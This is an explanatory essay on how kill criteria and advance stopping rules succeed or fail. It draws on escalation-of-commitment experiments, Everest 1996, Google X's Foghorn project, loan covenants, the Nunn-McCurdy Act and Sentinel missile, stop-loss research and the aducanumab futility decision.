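# How kill criteria fail: the case against quitting conditions set in advance

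## What is a kill criterion, and does setting one in advance help?

A kill criterion is a condition, set in advance, under which the people running a project will stop it. For example, an investor might decide to sell a stock if it falls below a certain price, or a company might decide to drop a new product if it hasn't reached a certain market share within two years. Other names for the idea include stop-loss, stopping rule, kill metric and, in mountaineering, turnaround time. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now writes about decision-making, popularised the term "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022). She offers them as a remedy for people's tendency to give up on failing projects too late.

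Experiments give some support to setting kill criteria in advance. The evidence is stronger for criteria set by somebody else than for criteria people write themselves, which is what Duke recommends.

### Duke's formula

Drake, in *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit*, gives Duke's usual wording: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." The Coaching for Leaders podcast notes for *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke* shorten this to "a state and a date". The state has to be something a person can check, such as a cost or a position on a mountain. The date matters because without one, people can keep waiting. A founder who will quit "if the customers don't come" can always say the customers are on their way. Duke's poker example, leaving the table after losing $2,000, needs no date because the player can count the chips after every hand.

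Wharton Executive Education's *It’s Not You—It’s Your Goals*, a short guide drawn from Duke's book, describes kill criteria as "unlesses" that people attach to a goal. For example, a team will keep developing a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within the next two months. Duke also advises people to find a "quitting coach" who will hold them to the condition. Her model is the angel investor Ron Conway. When a founder resists his advice to quit, Conway relents, agrees with the founder on what would count as success in the near future, and raises quitting again if the company falls short.

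Duke's rule is to quit when the expected value of going on is negative and to continue when it is positive. Money already spent doesn't count, because no decision will bring it back. A kill criterion stands in for that calculation. Whoever writes it is guessing in advance which observation would mean that the rest of the project is no longer worth its remaining cost. Duke accepts that the guess can become outdated. According to Russell, in *Goals Should Come With a Warning*, Duke wants people to re-evaluate their criteria from time to time and set new ones. That is sensible, but it partly conflicts with the purpose of setting a criterion in advance, since a person who may revise the condition is less tightly bound by it.

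### Escalation of commitment

Kill criteria are supposed to correct escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The psychologist Barry Staw started the experimental work on it in 1976, and most later studies follow a similar plan. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, is a typical example. Business students imagined themselves as long-serving directors of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy. They wrote a paragraph defending the strategy and said how much money, up to €1 million, they would put into it. Then they learned that it was doing badly and chose an amount again. The 38 students who got no further help put in an average of about €774,000 before the bad news and still put in about €624,000 after it.

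The case doesn't include the facts needed to judge whether that is too much, and Pala and colleagues say that neither persisting nor withdrawing is clearly right in such situations. The founding result, from Staw's 1976 study, is also less solid than its fame suggests. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which included a preregistered replication of that study, found only partial support for Staw's claims about personal responsibility.

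Duke said in an interview with Deloitte that people behave differently once they are "in the losses". They have sunk time and money into a project and want them back. The work has also become part of who they are, so walking away feels like admitting that their earlier decisions were mistakes. These pressures have little effect on the first day of a project, when nobody has lost anything yet. The argument for setting a kill criterion early is that whoever writes it has less to defend at that point than whoever later has to act on it.

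People who set a kill criterion at the start of a project do so when they know least about what the work will cost, what it might lead to and which measurements will matter. The criterion improves the decision only if removing bias helps more than deciding without later knowledge hurts.

### Everest, 1996

Duke's standard example is the turnaround time on Mount Everest. Climbers heading for the summit agree on a time to turn back, wherever they are, because they need daylight and bottled oxygen for the descent. The criterion's state is "not yet at the top" and its date is an hour in the early afternoon.

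On 10 May 1996 the New Zealand guide Rob Hall led a party of paying clients towards the summit of Everest. Jon Krakauer, a journalist in the party, describes the climb in *Into Thin Air* (1997). Hall had mentioned both one o'clock and two o'clock as turnaround times but had not chosen between them. Queues at the ropes slowed the climb. Late in the morning three clients, Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke, worked out that they could not reach the top in time, so they went down and survived. Hall reached the summit after two and waited there for another client, Doug Hansen, who arrived at around four. A storm caught the climbers still high on the mountain, and eight people died, including Hall and Hansen.

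Hall knew the rule very well. The year before, he had turned Hansen back a short way below the summit, and Hansen had returned for a second attempt. The case clearly illustrates how past investment can affect a decision, though nobody can know what Hall was thinking. It is also limited as evidence, because few people would now tell the story if the storm hadn't made the late climbers' choice fatal. It does show that an experienced leader with a sound rule and strong reasons to keep it can still break it.

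The three who turned round did so before the two o'clock deadline, acting on a forecast of where they would be by then.

### Project Foghorn

A forecast also settled the best-known business case. In 2013, a team at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot inventions, began Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral liquid fuel. Hannun, who led the project, describes it in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016). X asks its teams to agree on "kill metrics" at the start, when Hannun says a team is "relatively clear-headed" and has not yet invested much money or emotion.

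The team estimated that fuel sold at $8 for the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline would be competitive at the pump in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Distribution, marketing and profit would take $3, leaving $5 for making the fuel. The kill metric was based on this production cost rather than the pump price, and was set at $5 a gallon within five years.

The team then put half its effort into estimating costs. A chemical engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries made sure that the estimates covered maintenance, labour, taxes and overhead. The team did make fuel, but Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* puts the likely cost after two years at nearer $15 a gallon, when ordinary gasoline had fallen to about $3. Hannun recalls being tempted to carry on and thinking that a breakthrough might be close. She ended the project early,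 once it was clear that the team would not reach $5 a gallon within five years.

Foghorn had advantages that most projects lack. Fuel is a commodity, so a single number captured nearly everything that mattered, and the team had somebody who could estimate that number honestly. The estimate also missed the target by a factor of three, so there was little to argue about. Hannun gives a further reason for stopping, which is that the fuel still needed specialised early-stage research and X was not the best place to do it. That alone might have ended the project. Foghorn is still a good example of the method working as Duke says it does, because it gave a reluctant leader a number to check her optimism against.

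### What the experiments found

Single cases cannot settle whether advance conditions help in general, because nobody sees the same project run without one. Experimenters can make that comparison.

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation. According to Pala and colleagues, one had decision makers write down minimum target levels and treat a miss as grounds for changing policy. After bad news, people who had done this put less money into the losing option. Two other methods also worked: lowering the threat a bad result posed to the decision maker's standing, and telling people that others would judge them on how they decided. Carefully listing pros and cons did not help.

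The finding about minimum targets directly supports Duke's advice, but researchers have done little to check it. The replication atlas of FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists only one attempt to repeat *Deescalation strategies*, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. Those experiments dealt with accountability and did not test the finding about minimum targets, but their result gives a little more reason for caution about the 1992 paper.

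Senior executives were the subjects for Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. In controlled experiments the executives had to decide whether to withdraw a new product that was failing, and they showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tried five remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes | Little reduction in bias |
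| Drawing attention to what else the money could do | Little reduction in bias |
| Committing at launch to a stopping rule the manager writes | Little reduction in bias |
| Committing at launch to a predetermined stopping rule | Among the two most effective |
| Bringing in a new person to make the stop decision | Most effective, by a small margin |

No remedy removed the bias altogether. The difference between the two kinds of stopping rule is awkward for Duke's method, because it shows that committing early was not enough. Both groups committed in advance, at the same moment, but only the group given a ready-made rule benefited much. Perhaps managers who wrote their own rule felt free to reinterpret it, or wrote a lenient one to begin with. Duke's quitting coach may partly make up for this, since the coach is a second person with less to defend.

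Competition seems to weaken self-set limits further. Hafenbrädl and Woike's *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports three experiments with 1,229 participants using a dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a sum of money but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. The runner-up would pay and win nothing, so has a reason to bid again. Most people, including experienced managers, ended up bidding more than €10 for €10. Asking participants to set an exit limit beforehand did not stop this, but previous experience of such an auction did, as did learning from what had happened to others. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the failure of exit limits to a "hot–cold empathy gap": a calm person cannot foresee how the contest will feel, and so sets a limit that has little effect once bidding begins. If they are right, the calm in which people set early criteria makes those criteria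 attractive but also easy to abandon.

A stopping rule can even make people less likely to stop. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case adapted from the executives' experiment, about a firm that makes valves for cars. Some students learned that the new valve had to hold at least 25% of its market; the others were given no minimum. After two years, its share was 23.75%. Of the students with the rule, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those without it. The effect came mostly from students who had played no part in the launch and so might have judged it more objectively. Among them, 68.8% of those with the rule continued, compared with 35.5% of those without it. A second version, with a 10% minimum and a 9.5% result, showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

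Liang argues that the minimum becomes a target. People start comparing the result with the nearby threshold instead of the distant original plan, so a near miss feels like something a little more effort could fix. Liang did not test how close the result has to be for this to happen, but the finding fits with Foghorn, where the estimate was three times the limit, too far over for people to hope that a little more effort would fix it.

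It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real organisations. Many of the participants were students, but this may matter less than it seems, since Liang cites a review of the field which found that students and working professionals escalate alike. The artificial setting is a bigger worry. Liang's task took about half an hour, and nobody's job depended on the answer. Participants were given figures that had already been measured, and they could not lobby for a softer threshold or redefine market share. Dunegan tested two other standard remedies in a working organisation and found conditional support for handing the decision to someone new, but none for reducing the risk that failure poses. Setting criteria in advance may not be common practice either. Liang cites a 2014 study of product development in which no team reported using a stopping rule to curb escalation.

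DFG's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a summary of a German research project under Stefan Schulz-Hardt, points out that stopping was the correct answer in all the earlier studies. A remedy therefore counted as a success whenever people invested less. It may have improved their judgement or only made them more timid, and the studies could not distinguish the two because every project in them should have been stopped.

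### Three ways a criterion can fail

A kill criterion can fail because its condition is never officially met, even though the project is in trouble. The measure may not detect the trouble, or people may have found a way to keep the number from crossing the threshold. A criterion can also fail as Hall's did, when the condition is met but the people in charge carry on, sometimes after rewriting it. Both failures produce a missed stop, a project that continues when it should have ended.

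The remaining failure, a wrongful stop, comes from obeying a bad criterion. The condition comes true, and everyone does as they promised and ends a project that should have continued, perhaps because waiting to learn more would have been worth the cost. In their experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester also distinguish persisting with failing projects from abandoning promising ones too early. A wrongful stop is harder to find afterwards than a missed one, because an auditor can add up the bills from a project that ran too long but can't see what a cancelled project would have become.

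## Why do projects carry on after their kill criteria should have stopped them?

Field evidence on limits that fail to stop projects comes from loan contracts and American weapons programmes. Borrowers get around some of the limits in their contracts, and weapons programmes usually continue after exceeding theirs.

### Passing the test and losing money

Suppose a firm launches a subscription service and agrees to close it unless it has 10,000 subscribers by 30 June. In May it is well short, so the team offers heavy discounts, and by the deadline 10,500 people have joined. Each subscriber cost $40 to recruit and will bring in only $25. The service has met its target and stays open, although the firm loses $15 on every subscriber, or $157,500 in all.

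This is the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure loses its value as a guide once people know they will be judged by it and act to change it. When the firm chose the figure of 10,000, it was treating subscriber numbers as a sign that people wanted the service at a price that would cover its costs. After the discounts, subscriber numbers no longer showed this. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, and the team may well have thought it was rescuing the service.

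A second condition, such as a ceiling on recruitment costs, would have caught this discount, but the team could still have improved the figures in other ways, such as by assuming that subscribers would stay longer than they do. Some measures are much harder to manipulate. A turnaround time on a mountain, for example, is safe from the Goodhart effect because climbers can't change what time it is.

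### Loan covenants

A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower agrees to keep while the loan lasts. Many covenants set financial limits, such as requiring the borrower to keep its short-term assets at 1.5 times its short-term debts or more. If the ratio falls below the limit, the lender gains new rights, which can include demanding immediate repayment. The covenant works much like a kill criterion for the loan, except that the lender can choose whether to act on it.

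Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested whether borrowers act to avoid breaching these limits. They used Dealscan, a database of private corporate loans that records actual covenant terms, which gave them a larger and more representative sample than earlier researchers had. They compared each borrower's reported figures with its limit. If borrowers ignored their limits, about as many should fall just below as just above. Dichev and Skinner found too few just below and too many just above.

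The pattern can't show what the borrowers did. Some may have adjusted their accounts, which would leave the lender no safer, while others may have put off spending or raised new capital, as the lender wanted.

Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and got similar results, although these depended partly on how wide a band around the limit they counted as "just above" or "just below". They also found the pattern in newer data, from 2000 to 2019. However, they didn't find it when they looked only at the most common financial covenants. Borrowers seem to avoid breaching some limits, but the evidence doesn't show that this holds for every kind.

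### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

Weapons programmes show more clearly what happens after a project meets its kill condition. Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile system. At first the act only required the Pentagon to report overruns. Senator John Tower compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". In 2009 Congress added a presumption that the Pentagon would cancel the programmes with the worst overruns.

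Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the procedure, which covers only the largest programmes:

1. The Pentagon records a baseline when a programme formally starts. It includes the expected cost per unit, which is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. The act also tracks procurement cost per unit separately.
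2. If either unit cost rises 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one, the programme has a "significant" breach and the Pentagon must tell Congress.
3. A rise of 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original is a "critical" breach. The Pentagon must then find out why costs grew and estimate the cost of alternatives.
4. The Secretary of Defense must terminate the programme or certify it in writing within 60 days of the cost report to Congress. Certification means vouching that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. The programme must also matter more than those losing money to pay for it, and have managers who can control further cost growth.
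5. If the Secretary certifies the programme, the Pentagon withdraws its most recent development or production approval, restructures it and has to approve it again.

Few programmes are terminated after a critical breach. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counts 39 critical breaches from 1997 to 2009. The Congressional Research Service lists another 13 from 2010 to 2015, and links four terminations to critical breaches over the whole period: a naval missile defence system, an armed reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a military radio. That is about one termination for every 13 critical breaches.

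Even four may be an overcount. GAO found only two programmes up to 2009 that had failed to win recertification, and it couldn't tell whether a breach had ended several others, including the VH-71 helicopter. GAO's *Application of Lessons Learned and Best Practices in the Presidential Helicopter Program* (2011) reports that the VH-71 had cost close to $3 billion by the time the Pentagon terminated it, and also mentions delays and doubts about its performance.

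POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, from a group that campaigns against government waste, treats the scarcity of cancellations as evidence that the act isn't working. That doesn't quite follow, because a breach is a poor guide to whether a programme is worth finishing. The unit cost includes money already spent, which Duke's rule leaves out. It can also rise when the Pentagon buys less. The Pentagon once cut an order for small guided bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach. Congress has since relaxed the requirements for critical breaches that result mainly from changes in the number ordered.

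Still, the certification is a weak test. Representative David McCurdy said the act was meant to make senior officials ask whether a programme was worth continuing at its new cost. A cost estimate can be "reasonable" however high it is, as long as it is believable. Comparing the programme with others comes closer to addressing McCurdy's question, but the official who makes the comparison runs the department that wants the weapon.

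The test also comes late. Of the 37 breaches of both kinds from 2007 to 2015, 20 happened during production, when less money is left to save. Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first good reason to suspect a critical breach and the Secretary's certification.

Managers can also sometimes keep the figure below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service cites a media report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58. The programme manager reportedly said the cut was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach".

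### Moving the baseline

Before 2006, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by rebaselining, which means resetting the plan against which overruns are measured. Suppose a missile is planned to cost $100 million and the estimate rises to $124 million, a 24% increase that is just short of a critical breach. The Pentagon adopts $124 million as its new baseline, and the estimate then rises to $153 million. The second increase is only about 23%, so the missile has still had no critical breach, though it now costs 53% more than originally planned.

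Congress responded by adding the original baseline as a second point of comparison. In the Pentagon's cost reports for 2005, the first to reflect the change, GAO found that 13 of the 17 breaches came from comparisons with the original baseline.

The Pentagon may still revise the original baseline after a critical breach. Without this exception, a programme that had passed the 50% mark would stay in breach permanently. But it also means that a programme can come out of the act's severest procedure with its past overruns no longer counting against it.

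Congress has also narrowed the reach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which covers only "major" programmes. The defence law of December 2025 raised the cost at which a programme counts as major, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per unit had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The increase was a critical breach, so the programme had to end unless the Secretary of Defense certified it.

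In July 2024 the Pentagon announced that the Sentinel had met the conditions to continue. It withdrew the programme's development approval and estimated that a modified version would cost $141 billion. The Washington Times (2026) gives the original figure as $78 billion.

Within a year of certification, the Air Force had changed an important part of the plan. It had intended to refurbish the 450 existing Minuteman silos but discovered that most were unusable, according to *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* (Korda and Knight-Boyle, 2025), a critical account of the programme. The Air Force now plans to build 450 new silos, which officials expect to help control costs. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the sites could be on land the Air Force doesn't yet own.

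The Sentinel still had not received its new development approval in early December 2026, almost three years after the breach. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that new cost figures weren't ready. Wolfe's (2026) *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* reported on 5 December that approval was close.

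The schedule is in dispute too. In February, GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. The general in charge told Defense One (2026) that the GAO report "does not reflect where we are today". *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) gives the Air Force's earlier date of 2027.

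Whether this project should have been stopped depends largely on the alternative. Some members of Congress want the Air Force to consider extending the Minuteman's life instead. GAO says the delays may force the Air Force to keep the old missile until 2050 anyway, 14 years longer than planned. Air Force officials don't think a long-term extension is viable, and the missile's parts are ageing. Congress has also required the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert, which made it hard to threaten to cancel their replacement.

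A rule that rarely ends a programme can still force its managers to rethink it. According to GAO, the breach gave the Air Force a chance to settle the silo design and fix problems with the missile's requirements and design tools.

### Traders who planned to stop

Individual investors can waive their own limits without certifying anything to anyone. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared traders' plans, recorded by a brokerage, with what they later did, and ran experiments on the same question. In a 2020 draft, they reported sample sizes of 190,000 for the brokerage data and 940 for two experiments.

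People typically planned to carry on after gains and stop after losses. In practice they did the reverse, taking gains early and chasing losses.

Suppose someone can bet $10 on a fair coin up to three times and plans to stop at the first loss. Under pressure, they stop at the first win instead and keep betting after losses.

| Chance | Result under the plan | Result when the person does the reverse |
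|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Lose $10 | Win $10 |
| 1 in 4 | Break even | Break even |
| 1 in 8 | Win $10 | Lose $10 |
| 1 in 8 | Win $30 | Lose $30 |

The average result is zero either way, but the plan is to risk $10 for a chance of winning $30, while the actual behaviour is to risk $30 for a chance of winning $10. Somebody could reasonably accept the first gamble and refuse the second.

This suggests that a limit people can revise leads some of them to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Heimer and colleagues note that people will accept a series of fair or even unfavourable bets but turn down a single favourable one. They seem to accept the series partly because they plan to quit at a limit. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because a series also offers more chances to win.

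Heimer and colleagues also found that more people accepted the risk when they could commit to their plan. Some people apparently doubt that they will stop as planned, and decline the risk unless something will force them to. A binding limit may therefore increase risk-taking too, but the people it attracts get the gamble they chose, whereas people who wrongly trust themselves to keep a revisable limit end up with a different gamble.

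### Taking the decision away

People who don't trust themselves to obey a limit can have a machine enforce it. With a stop-loss order, a broker's system automatically sells an investment once its price falls to a set level. In *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) used a laboratory market to test how such orders affect investors' tendency to sell winners too readily and hold on to losers, known as the disposition effect.

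One group of investors could set prices, above or below the current price, at which the system would sell for them. Another group only got a reminder of their plan when the price reached their limit. Automatic selling significantly reduced the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners too soon and hold losers too long, but the reminder did not. Fischbacher and colleagues had reported in a 2015 draft that the improvement came from investors selling more of their losers, while they sold winners at a similar rate. Forgetting the plan evidently wasn't the main problem, since the reminder made so little difference. These results don't show whether selling at the limit makes money.

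An automated sale follows whatever order the investor sets, so an investor who is reluctant to take a loss can set an order that avoids one. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors’ Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, found that investors with losing positions were more likely to set their selling price at or above what they had paid. Such an order sells the investment only if its price recovers.

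Most projects can't be sold automatically. A company can get closer to an automatic stop by letting the budget run out on the deadline, so that continuing requires a new decision. It can also have somebody else make the case for stopping. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a food company that appointed a full-time "project killer", an expert in food technology and the business. He keeps a database of every active research project and uses it to argue for continuing or ending each one. He reviews them continuously instead of at set meetings, so supporters have few formal chances to pitch a failing project again.

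In three years the company went from more than 560 projects to just over 200, and the article says profits benefited greatly. This fits the experiment with executives, in which a new decision maker was the most effective remedy. But this is a consultancy's account of one company, with no similar company for comparison, and nobody knows how many of the roughly 350 dropped projects would have succeeded. The article says the role suits fast-moving consumer goods better than films or oil and gas, where production lead times are long.

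### When a waiver is right

Overriding a criterion isn't always a failure. Dichev and Skinner found that private lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires". Borrowers breach them fairly often, and not always because they are in financial trouble. Lenders rarely call in the loan, but they can use the threat of doing so to examine the business and renegotiate, perhaps for a higher interest rate or stricter limits on new borrowing. Borrowing by listed American firms drops sharply after a breach and stays lower, so a lender that keeps the loan going hasn't necessarily ignored the warning.

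A company could use kill criteria in the same way, setting them tightly and making a project's team justify it again after a breach. The company would need a judge who is willing to say no. Lenders have reason to be strict because they lose their own money if they are too lenient. The Pentagon, by contrast, judges its own programmes and can ask Congress for more money.

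## When is obeying a kill criterion the mistake?

A company can lose by following its kill criterion if the project it ends was worth continuing. This can happen when the criterion only allows for funding the whole project or ending it, even though the company could spend a little to find out more.

### Paying to find out

Suppose a project needs another $60 million and has a 20% chance of being worth $150 million. If the company judges it as a single commitment, the expected loss is $30 million (0.2 × 150 − 60 = −30), so the company kills it.

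Now suppose the first $10 million buys a test that shows for certain whether the project will succeed, and the company spends the other $50 million only if it will. The project is then worth 0.2 × (150 − 50) − 10 = +10, although its chance of success is the same as before. The extra $40 million is option value, the value of being able to learn more before deciding whether to continue. It comes from the 80% of cases in which the company avoids spending the other $50 million.

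The project needs a 40% chance of success to be worth funding as a single commitment, but only a 10% chance if it is funded in two stages. A company that stops every project with less than a 40% chance will therefore end many that are worth taking as far as the test. Its record will still look good, because most of those projects would have failed.

Few real tests are so decisive. If half of the doomed projects also passed, the company would waste $50 million in 40% of cases, and the project would be worth −$10 million (0.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 10). If the company meant to go ahead whatever the test showed, the value would fall back to −$30 million. Option value depends on the company's willingness to stop later, so it still needs a kill criterion, one that applies after the test.

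### When a stop-loss pays

The value of a stop-loss rule depends on whether past losses predict future ones. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, define such rules as predetermined policies that reduce a portfolio's exposure once its cumulative losses reach a threshold. In the simple version they analyse, an investor sells everything and holds a safe asset if the portfolio's total return over a fixed number of recent periods falls below a limit. The investor buys back after a single period in which the portfolio does well enough.

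They measure the benefit by the "stopping premium", the expected return with the rule minus the expected return without it:

stopping premium = share of time out of the portfolio × (safe return − portfolio's expected return during that time)

If returns follow a random walk, past returns give no information about future ones, so the portfolio's prospects are as good after a loss as before it. A stop-loss rule that moves the investor into a safe asset after a loss therefore always lowers the expected return, provided the portfolio normally earns more than the safe asset. For example, if the portfolio earns five percentage points more a year and the rule keeps the investor out of it a fifth of the time, the expected return falls by one point a year. The rule may still make returns steadier, which some people would pay for.

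A stop-loss rule can raise returns when they trend, meaning that bad periods tend to follow bad periods. Kaminski and Lo show that the trend has to be strong. For a reasonable rule, a correlation between one period's return and the next is enough if it is at least as large as the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility). A portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a monthly ratio of about 0.29, so a correlation of about 0.29 between its monthly returns would be enough. If returns tend to reverse instead, the rule does extra harm because it sells before the recovery.

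Kaminski and Lo also tried the rule on American stock-index and Treasury futures from 1993 to 2011. Versions that operated over days mostly lowered returns. Some that operated over a month or longer raised them, in one case by 1.5% while cutting volatility by 5%. Because Kaminski and Lo tested many combinations of settings, the best results probably overstate how well the rule works.

Duke's rule of leaving the poker table after losing $2,000 is a stop-loss too. A player who is better than her opponents has the same edge after losing the money as before, so by leaving she gives up money she could expect to win. The rule helps if losing makes her play badly, or if the loss is evidence that she has misjudged the table. Missed project targets also differ in how well they predict later results. Repeated failures of a core technology probably predict more failures, whereas a delay caused by a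 supplier the company has since replaced may predict very little.

### Quitting when the budget runs out

People also stop too early without any formal rule. Chip Heath (1995) argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* that people set mental budgets and track their spending against them. In a laboratory study with real money, his subjects quit once they had spent the budget, even when the next investment would have paid for itself. He expected people to overspend mainly when they had set no budget or could not easily track their spending.

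Suppose a finished repair will be worth $100. The owner has already spent $100 on it and needs another $20 to finish. Paying $20 to get $100 is worthwhile, but an owner who is thinking about the budget refuses, because the total bill would be $120 for something worth $100. This is a sunk-cost error, like escalation, but here the owner stops when they should continue.

Heath's result helps fill a gap in the escalation research, which nearly always studied cases where stopping was the right answer. It also counts against letting a project's money run out on its deadline to force a decision, because people may stop just because the budget is empty.

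### The aducanumab trials

Drug developers take more care over stopping rules than most organisations do, and one of their rules led to a famous dispute. It concerned aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the American company Biogen began two identically designed trials of the drug, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 1,638 and 1,647 patients. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo. The main measure was patients' decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

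Biogen set a futility rule, a kill criterion for a trial that seems unlikely to succeed, in advance. Once enough time had passed for about half the patients to finish, statisticians would calculate the conditional power for each dose in each trial. This is the probability that the final result would show a significant benefit, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the data still to come. If all four figures were below 20%, Biogen could stop both trials.

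The calculation required an estimate of the drug's effect in the rest of each trial, which was to come from the two trials' pooled results. Pooling makes this estimate more precise if the drug works equally well in both trials. The method also assumed that the effect would stay the same as each trial went on.

Both assumptions looked doubtful by the time of the check. The high dose looked helpful in EMERGE and harmful in ENGAGE. Biogen had also raised the target dose partway through the trials, in 2017, from 6 to 10 mg per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant called APOE4, who made up about two-thirds of patients. EMERGE had enrolled its patients later, so more of them received the higher dose.

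The pooled calculation nevertheless put both trials below 20%. An independent committee reviewed the results and recommended stopping, and Biogen announced the end of the trials on 21 March 2019. Patients had continued to produce data while the analysis was under way, and the final dataset had 65% more observations than the one used for the futility check. The high-dose results compare as follows:

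| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline against placebo at the futility check | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power using pooled results | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power using the trial's own results | 59% | 0% |
| Decline against placebo in the final data | 22% less | 2% more |

The final result was statistically significant in EMERGE (p = 0.012) but not in ENGAGE (p = 0.833). The futility rule would not have stopped the trials if it had used each trial's own results. In October 2019 Biogen said it would apply for approval. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* quotes the company's statement that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect".

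The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale in the United States, had been discussing the data with Biogen since the summer. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company in a year. In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers voted for approval.

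In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a substitute measure thought to predict benefit, in this case the reduction in plaque. The agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months. After an internal expert council responded unfavourably, the agency took three weeks to grant accelerated approval. Biogen had to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefited.

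In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling the drug and end that confirmatory trial before it finished. The company had failed to find a partner or outside money, and it expected the field to have advanced by the time the drug could win full approval. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy.

### Was the rule wrong, or the reversal?

The case against the rule is strongest on statistical grounds. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, calculated how often a 20% threshold would wrongly flag a trial of a drug that works as well as its developers hoped. Their trials had a 90% chance of detecting that effect if they ran to the end, and the check came halfway:

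| Situation | Chance of wrongly reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| One trial, judged on its own results | 9.2% |
| Two trials, pooled, with the drug working in both | 4.6% |
| Two trials, pooled, with the drug working in only one | 17% for the trial in which it works |

Pooling halves the risk if its assumption holds and nearly doubles it if the assumption fails badly. The people making the decision could see that the trials disagreed. EMERGE was more likely than not to succeed if its trend continued. Gallo and Roychoudhury say that stopping a trial for futility in that position seems unique in their experience. In June 2019, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare futility.

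Critics of the reversal accept that the trials disagreed but draw a different conclusion. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the objections of Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician. After the dose increase, patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined about as fast as before. The placebo group declined faster than before, by an average of 1.75 points instead of 1.51, and Massie thought random variation in this group could explain the whole pattern. About a third of high-dose patients also had swelling or bleeding visible on brain scans, so many of them knew they were on the drug, which may have influenced their ratings.

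Another weakness in Biogen's explanation about dosing is that patients without the APOE4 variant, who received more of the full doses overall, did slightly worse on the drug than on placebo in EMERGE. Biogen's statisticians disputed Massie's account of the placebo group and said that leaving out scores recorded after the scan abnormalities did not change the overall result.

Even the favourable result was small. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients in EMERGE worsened by an average of 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. Several advisers doubted that patients would notice the difference.

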